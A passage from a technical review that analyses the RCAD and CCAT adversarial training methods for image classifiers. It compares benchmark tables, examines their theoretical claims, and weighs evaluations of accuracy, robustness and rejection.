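The distance that RCAD moves an image also changes during training. With two classes, the input gradient equals (1 − p) times the slope of the logit gap, where p is the probability of the true class. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the slope stays the same, the same α moves the image only a fiftieth as far. On an image that the model already fits, RCAD may act much like an ordinary confidence penalty on clean data. That cannot be its whole effect, because RCAD improved on standard training only when α was large.

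### Gains in clean accuracy

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and two random subsets of CIFAR-100, of 2,000 and 10,000 training images. On each, Setlur and colleagues added RCAD to four methods: ordinary data augmentation, label smoothing, MixUp, and CutOut and CutMix (which blank out part of an image or fill it from another image). They trained a ResNet-18 ten times per setting and chose checkpoints by validation accuracy. RCAD raised test accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons, and they reported a typical gain of 1 to 3 points.

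Their exact figures for RCAD without label smoothing or MixUp are more modest. The table shows clean accuracy in percent, and all the methods in it started from the same network.

| Dataset | Standard | FGSM training | ADA | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100, all 50,000 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
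| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.4 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.6 |

RCAD gained between 0.1 and 1.9 points over standard training, and more than one point only on the two small subsets.

RCAD did better in combination with label smoothing. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images, adding RCAD to smoothing raised accuracy from 29.2% to 32.2%. With 10,000 images, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, and with the full dataset, from 77.4% to 79.1%. In all three cases, the combination improved on standard training by at least the sum of the two methods' separate gains. With 2,000 images, for instance, RCAD alone added 1.9 points and smoothing alone 0.7, but the combination added 3.7. If the two methods simply had the same effect on different inputs, we would expect their gains to overlap.

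Setlur and colleagues also varied the amount of training data more finely, again on CIFAR-100:

| Training images | Standard | Label smoothing | FGSM training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| 2,000 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 |
| 10,000 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
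| 50,000 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.1 | 77.7 |

RCAD's gain over standard training falls from 2.9 percentage points with 500 images to 1.3 with 50,000. This fits the idea that RCAD suppresses accidental patterns, which are more common in small samples. But the share of the standard network's errors that RCAD removes rises from 3.3% to 5.5%, so whether it helps more with little data depends on the measure. Its advantage over label smoothing shrinks on both measures as the dataset grows from 1,000 images to 50,000.

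The two tables give different results for RCAD on the full CIFAR-100, 77.3% in the first and 77.7% in the second. The reported 95% confidence intervals are ±0.05 and ±0.06 points, so random variation between runs should not explain the 0.4-point gap. Either one figure is a mistake or the settings differed. RCAD's lead over ME-ADA is 0.2 points with the first figure and 0.6 with the second.

### How fair the comparison is

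FGSM training lowered clean accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 1.4 to 4.0 points, so RCAD beat it easily. But the adversarial training objective that Setlur and colleagues give uses only perturbed images, while RCAD also keeps the full loss on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet that including clean images in each batch recovers some clean accuracy, so part of RCAD's lead over FGSM training probably comes from training on clean images rather than from its uncertain targets.

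ME-ADA is a better comparison for RCAD because it also trains on the clean images, although it trains the model to be fully confident on the perturbed ones. RCAD beat it on all six benchmarks, but by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on the four full-size datasets. The 0.1-point lead on CIFAR-10 amounts to ten test images. When both methods also used label smoothing, RCAD's lead grew to 1.3 points on the full CIFAR-100 but was still only 0.05 points on CIFAR-10.

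Setlur and colleagues did not tune all the methods equally. They tuned label smoothing on validation data and chose α and λ for good results on their benchmarks, with separate values for the smallest one. For FGSM training, ADA and ME-ADA, they kept the settings from the original publications. Zhao and colleagues developed ME-ADA for changed images, such as corrupted photographs, so its settings may not be the best for clean accuracy. Tuning could easily close a gap of a few tenths of a point. It is less likely to explain the 1.5-point lead with 10,000 images, where RCAD used its general settings.

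The low p-values for these comparisons show that ten runs of one configuration reliably beat ten runs of another, but not that the second configuration was the best version of its method. All of these results also come from the group that invented RCAD. A replication with equal tuning would be most useful on the full-size datasets, where the leads are small.

### Larger networks, regression and cost

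The benefit was smaller on a bigger network. With a Wide ResNet-28-10, clean accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

| Training images | Standard | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| 50,000 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

RCAD still came first each time, but its gain over standard training was smaller on the larger network. The gain fell from 1.5 points on the ResNet-18 to 0.4 on the larger network with 10,000 images, and from about one point to 0.2 with all 50,000. This fits poorly with the explanation based on spurious features. If networks with more spare capacity fit more accidental patterns, the larger network should have had more to unlearn and so gained more from RCAD.

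A trial on ImageNet gave a similarly small gain. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 seven times with each method and reached 77.45% accuracy with the ordinary loss and 77.76% with RCAD. They call this result preliminary, partly because they reused the settings from Tiny-ImageNet. The pretrained network scored 69.81%, while Enomoto lists 76.13% for a standard ResNet-50, so most of the improvement from fine-tuning may just have brought the network up to standard accuracy.

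RCAD can also be used for regression, where the model predicts a number. The network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, and training raises its entropy at the perturbed input. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on test data for five small datasets. The reported intervals are between ±0.03 and ±0.07.

| Dataset | Standard | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
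| Boston | 2.85 | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| Concrete | 3.25 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Energy | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Yacht | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.54 |

RCAD had the best likelihood on four of the five datasets, though it practically tied with ME-ADA on Concrete. Unlike the entropy of a classifier's softmax output, the entropy of a Gaussian, ½ log(2πe · variance), has no maximum, and its slope with respect to the logarithm of the variance is always ½. The push towards uncertainty therefore stays equally strong when the model is very confident, whereas with softmax it nearly vanishes. Because the likelihood depends on both the predicted mean and the predicted variance, these gains may reflect better uncertainty estimates more than better predictions.

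RCAD adds about five lines of code. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Setlur and colleagues list its 30% increase in training time as a limitation. Counting the computations suggests a larger increase, because RCAD needs a second forward and backward pass for the moved images. The measured time presumably includes work that RCAD doesn't add, such as preparing the images. The comparison with ME-ADA is less clear. The main text says RCAD uses at most a fifth of the compute of multi-step methods, including ME-ADA, but an appendix to the earlier version says ME-ADA needs twice RCAD's compute.

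### Accuracy under attack and corruption

Setlur and colleagues also attacked their networks with one-step FGSM, without retuning anything for robustness. The figures are accuracies under attack, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.7 | 67.4 | 88.3 |
| FGSM training | 27.2 | 73.1 | 92.9 |
| ADA | 27.0 | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| ME-ADA | 27.6 | 74.8 | 93.1 |
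| RCAD | 28.1 | 74.5 | 93.0 |

RCAD looks about as robust as ME-ADA and slightly more robust than FGSM training, partly because its accuracy was higher before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered RCAD's accuracy by 2.7 points and the FGSM-trained network's by only 0.2.

The attack was very weak. It left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 88.3% accuracy, while the PGD attack of Jin and colleagues reduced their standard network's accuracy to below 0.1%. Setlur and colleagues give the strength of their attack as 0.05 in the L1 norm, the sum of the changes to all pixels, which is hard to compare with a limit on each pixel.

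FGSM is also an unusually favourable test for RCAD. RCAD flattens the model's output along the loss gradient, and FGSM moves the image once in nearly the same direction. An attack with several steps could move in other directions and find an error there. Jin and colleagues found this kind of gradient masking when they smoothed labels without adversarial training. The table therefore provides little evidence about whether RCAD withstands a serious attacker, and Setlur and colleagues claim only that it may be somewhat robust.

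The results on natural corruption are more convincing because they don't depend on an attacker following a gradient. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, RCAD and ME-ADA both consistently beat standard training. For some types of damage, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur, the gain was about 25 points. Setlur and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the two methods, even though RCAD trains for uncertainty on adversarially perturbed images and ME-ADA trains for certainty. For this kind of robustness, training on perturbed images at all may matter more than the choice of target.

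### How uncertainty can remove spurious features

Setlur and colleagues analyse a linear classifier to explain the gains in clean accuracy. Each input belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. Its first feature, the true one, equals β · y plus a little Gaussian noise, and the other d features are pure noise. The model predicts the sign of the score w · x, where w is the vector of feature weights and its length is limited to 1. The best classifier puts all its weight on the true feature. Standard training doesn't find this classifier because, in a small sample, some noise features happen to correlate with the labels.

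The analysis replaces the cross-entropy with a margin loss, max(0, γ − m), where m = y · (w · x) is positive for a correct prediction. An input with m below γ has a non-zero loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is −y · w. RCAD moves this input directly against the weight vector:

x′ = x − α · y · w

If w has length 1, the margin falls from m to exactly m − α. The analysis also replaces the entropy with exp(−|score|), which equals 1 on the decision boundary and falls on both sides of it, much as the true entropy does.

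The true feature has weight w₁ and contributes w₁β to the margin on average. If α is close to w₁β, the step cancels that contribution, and the moved inputs end up scattered around the boundary, mostly because of the noise features. Entropy is highest on the boundary, so training can raise it by shrinking the noise weights to reduce the scatter. Since the length of w is fixed at 1, the true weight then has to grow.

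Setlur and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with 20 training points, β = 0.5, d = 8, and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the true feature and 1 for each noise feature. After 100 iterations of standard training, test accuracy was near 70%, and further standard training improved only training accuracy. They then switched to RCAD with α = 0.7. Over the next 100 iterations, the weight on the true feature rose steadily to about 1, the noise weights fell to about zero, and test accuracy reached 100%.

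A classifier with 70% accuracy in this model has a weight of about 0.73 on the true feature and noise weights with a combined length of about 0.69. Its entropy measure, averaged over all possible inputs, is about 0.59, compared with 0.82 for the best classifier, so the objective clearly favours the best one. But most of this difference arises because the model was given a true feature with only a tenth of the standard deviation of each noise feature, so moving weight onto it greatly reduces the scatter. If the true feature also had a standard deviation of 1, the same change would raise the measure only from 0.50 to 0.51, and chance could easily hide such a small advantage in a sample of 20 points. In this model, RCAD favours the steadier feature, which happens to be the true one.

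### What the theorem requires

The main theorem says that RCAD recovers the best classifier. After a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε), the noise weights have a combined length of at most ε and the true weight is at least √(1 − ε²), with high probability. Leaving aside constants that the theorem does not specify, it assumes that

- the class separation β is at least as large as the step α and the largest variance of any feature,
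- the step α is at least as large as the margin γ and that same variance,
- β exceeds γ by at most a constant times the smallest variance,
- training starts from a classifier with few margin errors on the training data, and
- the training set is large enough, with a size that grows as 1/ε⁴.

The toy run does not satisfy these conditions, because its values of γ = 2, α = 0.7 and β = 0.5 are in the reverse of the order the theorem requires. Unspecified constants could explain some of the mismatch, but the proof begins with a formula that strictly requires α ≥ γ. The toy run therefore supports the intuition but does not test the theorem.

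The toy problem's 20 points are also far fewer than the theorem requires. For ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁴ alone is 10,000. With that much data, standard training would solve the toy problem without RCAD. Nearly every input has a margin below γ, so standard training points the weight vector along the average of y · x. The true entry of this average is about 0.5, and each noise entry is a chance deviation of about 1/√n. With 20 points, the eight noise entries have a combined length of about 0.63, which is more than the true entry. With 10,000 points, the length is about 0.03, which gives noise weights of about 0.06, below the theorem's 0.1. The guarantee therefore applies where RCAD is least needed, although RCAD is supposed to do well with little data.

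A more serious problem is that most training inputs are not displaced. The theorem's set-up allows only a small share to have a margin below γ, and the rest have zero loss and zero gradient. The entropy term therefore acts mainly on clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Raising entropy on these inputs means lowering their scores, which come mainly from the true feature.

Suppose β = 10, γ = 0.5 and α = 2, with a variance of 1 for every feature, which satisfies the stated inequalities. With a true weight of 0.5, margins average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about three inputs in a million move. The objective that RCAD should maximise is about 0.011. It falls to 0.0006 at a true weight of 0.8 and to 0.00007 at a true weight of 1, which gives the best classifier. Gradient ascent would therefore lower the true weight, contrary to the theorem. The limit on margin errors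 might eventually stop this decline but could not reverse it.

The error seems to be in one comparison in the proof. Setlur and colleagues argue that the moved inputs dominate because exp(βw₁ − α) is much larger than exp(−βw₁). In their formula, however, the first exponential is multiplied by a factor that becomes tiny when few inputs move, and in this example that factor more than cancels the advantage. The theorem as stated therefore cannot be relied on to support RCAD. The intuition about scatter still holds, but only where the step moves most inputs close to the boundary.

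### From the linear model to deep networks

A linear model has the same gradient direction everywhere, so each step exaggerates the same features in every input, and the model's output after the step is easy to predict. A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor predictor of the output after a large step. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the linear case and suggest extending it through the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as linear in its weights.

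Even for deep networks, the argument depends on adversarial directions consisting largely of spurious features. Setlur and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* as support, but the fragile patterns in that work do predict the label on new data. Unlearning them should reduce clean accuracy, as adversarial training usually does. Both views can hold if the gradient of an overfitted network mixes useful patterns with accidental ones and RCAD removes more of the accidental ones. The benchmark gains are compatible with this explanation, but they do not show which patterns the networks stopped using.

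A second toy problem comes closer to a direct test, because the spurious features are known. Its true boundary is curved, separating two moon-shaped groups of points in two dimensions, and all the other dimensions hold only noise. Setlur and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 128 hidden units on 20,000 examples. Test accuracies were:

| Training | 625 dimensions, noise 0.10 | 625 dimensions, noise 0.75 | 1,000 dimensions, noise 0.10 |
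|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| FGSM training | 78.8% | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| ME-ADA | 90.9% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| RCAD | 94.9% | 89.6% | 87.1% |

In the first setting, standard training reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so it had fitted the noise. RCAD found a boundary close to the true one, which shows that it can suppress spurious features in at least a small non-linear network. But ME-ADA achieved 10.5 of RCAD's 14.5 points of improvement in that setting while training for full confidence in the true label, so most of the benefit did not require an uncertain target. The remaining four points could come from the target, but RCAD also perturbed its inputs by a different rule and, at least in the image experiments, used a step size about ten times as large.

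## Lowering the target with distance and rejecting uncertain inputs

RCAD trains for uncertainty to classify ordinary images better, but uncertainty can also improve security. A model that is confident on clean images and uncertain on attacked ones can withhold its prediction whenever its confidence is low. An attacker who causes a wrong prediction then gains nothing, because nobody receives it. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) introduces CCAT, a method based on this idea.

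CCAT's perturbations are as small as those of ordinary adversarial training, so the original label remains correct, but the model doesn't have to predict it. Stutz and colleagues chose an uncertain target because they wanted robustness to extend beyond the perturbation budget used in training. With a one-hot target, the network learns to be fully confident up to the edge of the budget, but it can't keep predicting the same class in every direction, because it would eventually reach inputs from other classes. Its prediction has to change somewhere, often just past the edge, whereas a uniform output can continue indefinitely.

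### The algorithm

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with one-hot targets. CCAT treats each image in the other half as follows:

1. An attack searches within the budget ε for the change δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability.
2. CCAT measures the distance ‖δ‖, which is the largest change to any pixel.
3. It calculates the label's weight, λ(δ) = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ.
4. It trains the model on the changed image with the target λ(δ) · one-hot + (1 − λ(δ)) · uniform.

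The usual attack lowers the probability of the true class, but to avoid rejection an attacker also needs the model to be confident in a wrong class. Suppose that class 1 is true and the attack can reach either (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) or (0.30, 0.69, 0.01). The first output has the higher cross-entropy, 3.9 against 1.2, but the second is more likely to pass a confidence threshold, so CCAT's attack selects the second.

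The target is a smoothed label with γ = 1 − λ, so the smoothing grows with distance. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10, which makes it grow very quickly. The last column assumes ten classes.

| Distance, as a share of the budget | λ with ρ = 1 | λ with ρ = 10 | True class's target with ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
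| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The target is thus almost uniform over the outer half of the budget. Intermediate distances still matter because the attack can stop well short of the edge. It sometimes starts at the clean image, discards any step that doesn't raise its objective, and keeps the best point it finds.

### Two inputs within reach of each other

Stutz and colleagues support their claim about accuracy with a classification problem that has only two possible inputs, the numbers 0 and ε. Input 0 always belongs to class 2 and makes up a share p₀ of the data, say 0.3. Input ε always belongs to class 1. The attacker can change either input into the other.

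Adversarial training trains the model to predict class 2 at both positions for 30% of the data and class 1 at both for the other 70%. The loss is lowest when the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 everywhere, which misclassifies every input at 0, or 30% of the data. Adding an equal share of clean inputs to the loss does not change this optimum.

CCAT asks for less on the inputs that the attack has moved. At position 0, the model sees clean inputs of class 2 with weight 0.3 and moved inputs of class 1 with weight 0.7. The target for the moved inputs gives class 2 a probability of (1 − λ)/2, where λ is the label's weight at the full distance ε. The best output for class 2 is the average of the two targets:

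0.3 + 0.35 · (1 − λ)

The probability of the correct class at position 0 exceeds one half if λ is below 3/7, and the model then also classifies position ε correctly. The power rule always sets λ to 0 at the full distance. The model then gives the correct class a probability of 0.65 at position 0 and 0.85 at position ε, so it makes no errors on clean data.

The general proposition limits λ(ε) to the smaller of p₀/(1 − p₀) and (1 − p₀)/p₀, but this condition is not sufficient for every p₀. If the model gives almost the same output everywhere, the attack may gain nothing by moving the inputs, so they stay where they are and keep their one-hot targets. Such a model has a low loss when one class is rare. At p₀ = 0.1 with λ = 0, its total loss over the clean and attacked parts is 0.65, compared with 0.89 for the best model that classifies both inputs correctly. CCAT's optimum then misclassifies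 the rarer 10%. The proof fails here because it leaves out a jump in the loss where the two outputs become equal. At p₀ = 0.3, the near-constant model has a loss of 1.22 and the correct model 1.07, so the example holds, but the result fails once the rarer input makes up less than about a fifth of the data.

The calculation contradicts Stutz and colleagues' further claim that CCAT preserves robustness in this problem. An attacker who moves an input from 0 to ε gets a wrong answer with confidence 0.85, and one who moves an input from ε to 0 gets a wrong answer with confidence 0.65. A threshold that keeps 99% of the clean inputs has to accept both. No classifier could do better on both inputs without losing accuracy, because a moved input is identical to a genuine one.

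The example works only if genuine inputs of different classes lie within one perturbation budget of each other. Stutz and colleagues do not measure how often this happens in real data, and indirect evidence suggests it is rare. In the memorisation experiment of Dong and colleagues, a TRADES network fitted random labels on almost all perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. This would have been impossible if many of those images had been that close to each other, although PGD may have missed some conflicts. Overlap therefore probably does not explain CCAT's accuracy on real images. A simpler explanation is that CCAT never requires the network to recognise strongly perturbed images.

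### Counting refusals

A model that may refuse needs a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set it on 1,000 held-out clean images, so that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones pass. For CCAT on SVHN, the threshold was about 0.6. They then report a robust error with rejection:

images with an accepted wrong answer / images with any accepted answer

The evaluation counts an image if the model accepts its clean version, its attacked version or both. Rejecting an attacked image is never an error, whereas ordinary robust accuracy requires the model to label it correctly.

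Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly and accepts them all. An attack then makes the model misclassify all 100, but the model rejects 60 of the attacked versions. Its robust error with rejection is 40%, yet its ordinary robust accuracy is 0%, not 60%.

CCAT's real figures are close to this example. Against the attack that maximises confidence, its error on CIFAR-10 was 95.0% without rejection and 63.0% with it. Adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images had an error of 61.3% without rejection and 60.9% with it. On SVHN, rejection lowered CCAT's error from 91.0% to 38.5%, but lowered the adversarially trained network's error only from 56.9% to 54.9%. Measured without rejection, as the earlier methods were, CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 5%, so nearly all its protection depends on someone being able to handle the rejected inputs.

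### Clean accuracy and unseen attacks

Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual 8 out of 255. They tested it on attacks not used in training. The L₂ attack limits the length of the whole change to 2, the L₁ attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to 24, and the L₀ attack changes at most ten pixels. For each image, they kept the most confident adversarial example any attack found.

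The table gives errors in percent. Every column except clean error is measured with rejection. "Mixed" means adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, and "full" means adversarial training on attacked images only.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Budget 0.03 (trained) | Budget 0.06 | L₂ | L₁ | L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 3.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.7 |
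| SVHN, mixed | 3.4 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 |
| SVHN, full | 5.9 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 89.4 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 19.4 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 |
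| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |

CCAT avoided most of the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 1.8 points higher than that of standard training, while the error rate of mixed adversarial training was 8.3 points higher. On SVHN, CCAT had a lower error rate than standard training. Mixed adversarial training is the fairest comparison because, like CCAT, it trains on clean images for half of each batch.

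Stutz and colleagues go further and claim that, with rejection, CCAT's clean error is at least as low as standard training's on every dataset. For CIFAR-10, they report 6.7% for CCAT and 7.4% for standard training, but their comparison of different values of ρ gives 8.7% for what appears to be the same CCAT network. The higher figure looks more plausible because CCAT's robust error is about 8.5 points above the reported success rate of attacks on correctly classified images, and most of that difference should come from clean errors. If 8.7% is correct, the claim is false for CIFAR-10.

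Protection against attacks beyond the training budget varied between datasets. On MNIST, raising the attack budget from the training value of 0.3 to 0.4 increased mixed adversarial training's error from 1.7% to 100%, but CCAT's only from 7.4% to 11.9%. On CIFAR-10, CCAT was about as vulnerable as the other networks when the attack budget was twice the training budget. CCAT did best on images far from any real data. When attacks altered random noise to produce a confident prediction, CCAT rejected every resulting image on all three datasets, while adversarially trained networks accepted between 72% and 100%.

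### Errors that the attacks missed

The reported L₂ errors for CCAT are too low. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.03 moves the image an L₂ distance of 0.03 · √3072, or about 1.66, which is within the limit of 2. The L₂ attacker can therefore use every adversarial example from the first attack column, so CCAT's true L₂ error should be at least about 68% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on SVHN, instead of the reported 52.2% and 29.0%. These values are still well below those for mixed and full adversarial training, but they remove most of CCAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10.

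The attacks' success also depended heavily on where they started and how long they ran. On SVHN, an attack from the clean image produced an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. An attack from a random point produced only 5.2% after 2,000 steps. The best single run produced an error of 23.6%, but all the attacks combined produced 39.1%. For mixed adversarial training, the best run produced 52.1% and the combination 56.0%.

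Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, but the same pattern suggests gradient masking. An attacker who gets past the nearly flat output around an image may still find a confident error. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) point out that attackers who know the rejection rule can work around it unless confidence stays low everywhere near a clean image. They say CCAT aims for this, but that experiments alone can't rule out a stronger attack.

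Their alternative is a classifier that votes over many noisy copies of an input. If the vote is lopsided enough, they can guarantee with high probability that no change to the input below a certain length produces a wrong and confident answer. On CIFAR-10, this length was up to 20.9% greater than the corresponding length for a model that could not refuse to answer.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested CCAT independently on CIFAR-10. They set thresholds that keep 95% of correctly classified inputs and measured accuracy on all accepted inputs, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Stutz and colleagues. The attacks had a budget of 8. PGD took 100 steps with ten restarts, and the multi-target attack pushed each image towards different wrong classes.

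| Training | Clean | PGD | Multi-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 86.1% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| CCAT | 92.4% | 51.7% | 34.2% |

CCAT kept its advantage on clean images and also beat TRADES on all ten types of image corruption in the comparison, for example by 76.3% to 63.5% on fog. But CCAT lost 17.5 points when the attack changed from ordinary PGD to one that aims at a wrong class, while TRADES lost four. The second attack is close to the one CCAT itself uses, so the ordinary PGD results had greatly overstated CCAT's robustness.

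Neither attack in the table was designed to fool the rejection rule. Pang and colleagues also ran attacks that were, against their own rejection method and some other baselines, but not against CCAT. Those results therefore don't show how well CCAT withstands an attacker who targets its threshold.

### The true class or the predicted class

Pang and colleagues object that CCAT calibrates the wrong quantity. Its target specifies how the probability of the true class should fall with distance, but the rejection rule uses the highest probability, which belongs to a wrong class when the input is misclassified.

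The objection is weaker for the training images. CCAT's target also specifies a low probability for every wrong class, and its attack searches for inputs where the network violates this. A network that fitted these targets everywhere would make no confident errors near the training images. But networks don't fit the targets perfectly on new images, and high confidence alone doesn't show where they have failed.

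Pang and colleagues would prefer to reject by true confidence, the probability that the model gives the correct class. When a model's ordinary confidence exceeds one half, true confidence completely separates correct predictions from wrong ones, because a correct prediction has true confidence above one half and a wrong one leaves less than one half for the true class. On an adversarially trained network under ten-step PGD, rejecting by true confidence gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for ordinary confidence.

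But nobody knows the correct class at test time, so they train a small extra network to estimate it. Their rectified confidence is

confidence × A(x)

where the extra network outputs A(x), a number between 0 and 1, and trains to make the product match the true confidence. The ideal A(x) is 1 for a correct prediction and below 1 for a wrong one. If its error is at most ξ/2 and the ordinary confidence c exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), the product still separates right from wrong:

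- For a correct prediction, the product is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is above one half.
- For a wrong prediction, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so the product is at most 1 − c(1 − ξ/2), which is below one half.

With ξ = 0.5, for example, the required confidence is 0.67. The guarantee assumes that the extra network is accurate on the attacked input, which is hard to achieve. The value of ξ is also unknown when the model is in use.

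Adding the extra network to CCAT raised accuracy modestly, from 92.4% to 94.1% on clean images, from 51.7% to 53.9% under PGD and from 34.2% to 36.5% under the multi-target attack. Pang and colleagues had identified a real weakness, but correcting it recovered only a small part of the accuracy CCAT loses under attack.

### The price of refusing

A defender who rejects every perturbed image also rejects many that the model would have classified correctly. Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) measured this on MNIST in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, using adversarial examples they created on a separate network with a budget of only 0.05. Without rejection, CCAT classified 91.2% of these examples correctly. With a rejection threshold of 0.3, it rejected all of them, but only 0.1% of clean images.

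This follows from the target. With the original budget of 0.3 and ρ = 10, a change of 0.05 is a sixth of the budget and gives a λ of about 0.16. The true class's target is then about 0.25, below the threshold, so a network that had learned its targets perfectly would reject every such image. With ρ = 1, the same image would have a target of 0.85 and pass.

Fentham and colleagues combine sixteen networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question about the class. An error-correcting code repairs a few wrong answers, and the system rejects the input if there are too many. At a budget of 0.05, it classified 97.6% of the transferred images correctly and made errors on 1.6%. At 0.3, it made errors on 87.1% with full correction and 43.5% without correction, while CCAT made no errors because it rejected every image. The attack was ordinary PGD, which doesn't optimize for high confidence, so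 this result doesn't show that CCAT would withstand an adaptive attacker. Stutz and colleagues had already found a 7.4% error for CCAT at that budget.

Lowering ρ would preserve more correct answers but make the model somewhat less secure. On CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 1 to 10 reduced CCAT's robust error with rejection from 72.4% to 63.0% and raised its clean error without rejection only from 9.7% to 10.1%. The pattern on SVHN was less regular, and robust error was lowest, at 32.8%, when ρ was 6.

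A trainer can also shrink the budget. Researchers who later used CCAT as a baseline for calibration found that a budget of 0.01 or less improved calibration more, with only a small loss of clean accuracy. They list a training step of 0.025, which is larger than the budget. If that isn't a misprint and the attack used the sign of the gradient, a single step would push almost every pixel to its limit. The target would then be uniform for images whose pixels had changed by less than 3 out of 255.

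## How far and in which direction the input is moved

RCAD raised clean accuracy and ordinary adversarial training lowered it, but the two methods differ both in their targets and in how far they move the input. Setlur and colleagues argue that both differences matter for test accuracy. Checking this takes at least four runs, one with a small step and one with a large step for each kind of target.

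### Four combinations, three of them run

Setlur and colleagues ran three of the four. The table splits the uncertain targets into two rows because the team tried both label smoothing and an entropy reward on the moved inputs.

| Target on the moved input | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|
| True label, full confidence | FGSM training: 1.4 to 4.0 points below standard training | Not run |
| True label, smoothed | α = 0.02: below RCAD on all six benchmarks | α = 0.5: similar to RCAD |
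| Entropy reward | α below 0.5: no benefit on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images | RCAD: 0.1 to 1.9 points above standard training |

In the entropy row, Setlur and colleagues varied the distance, α, from 0.1 to 1.2 and found that RCAD helped only when α was above about 0.5. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that distance matters when the target is uncertain, though it comes from a single small dataset. The threshold is not general, since RCAD also beat standard training on the five other benchmarks, where α was exactly 0.5.

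The smoothing row supports the same conclusion, although they published those results only as a bar chart. With α = 0.5, smoothing matched RCAD on some benchmarks and may have beaten it on a few. This did not surprise them, because they regard smoothing as a relaxed form of entropy maximisation. But their tuned weight for ordinary label smoothing was 0.2 on every dataset except the smallest. If they used the same weight here, the target still gave the true class a probability of 0.8. A target that mostly kept the label would then have done about as well as RCAD, even though RCAD's rationale is that no label is correct so far from the original image.

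Other experiments better isolate the target's effect at small distances. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and softened targets recovered about a fifth of the drop. CCAT avoided most of the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Less confident targets therefore reduced the drop caused by small steps, but CIFAR-10 accuracy remained below that of standard training in both cases.

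### The missing run

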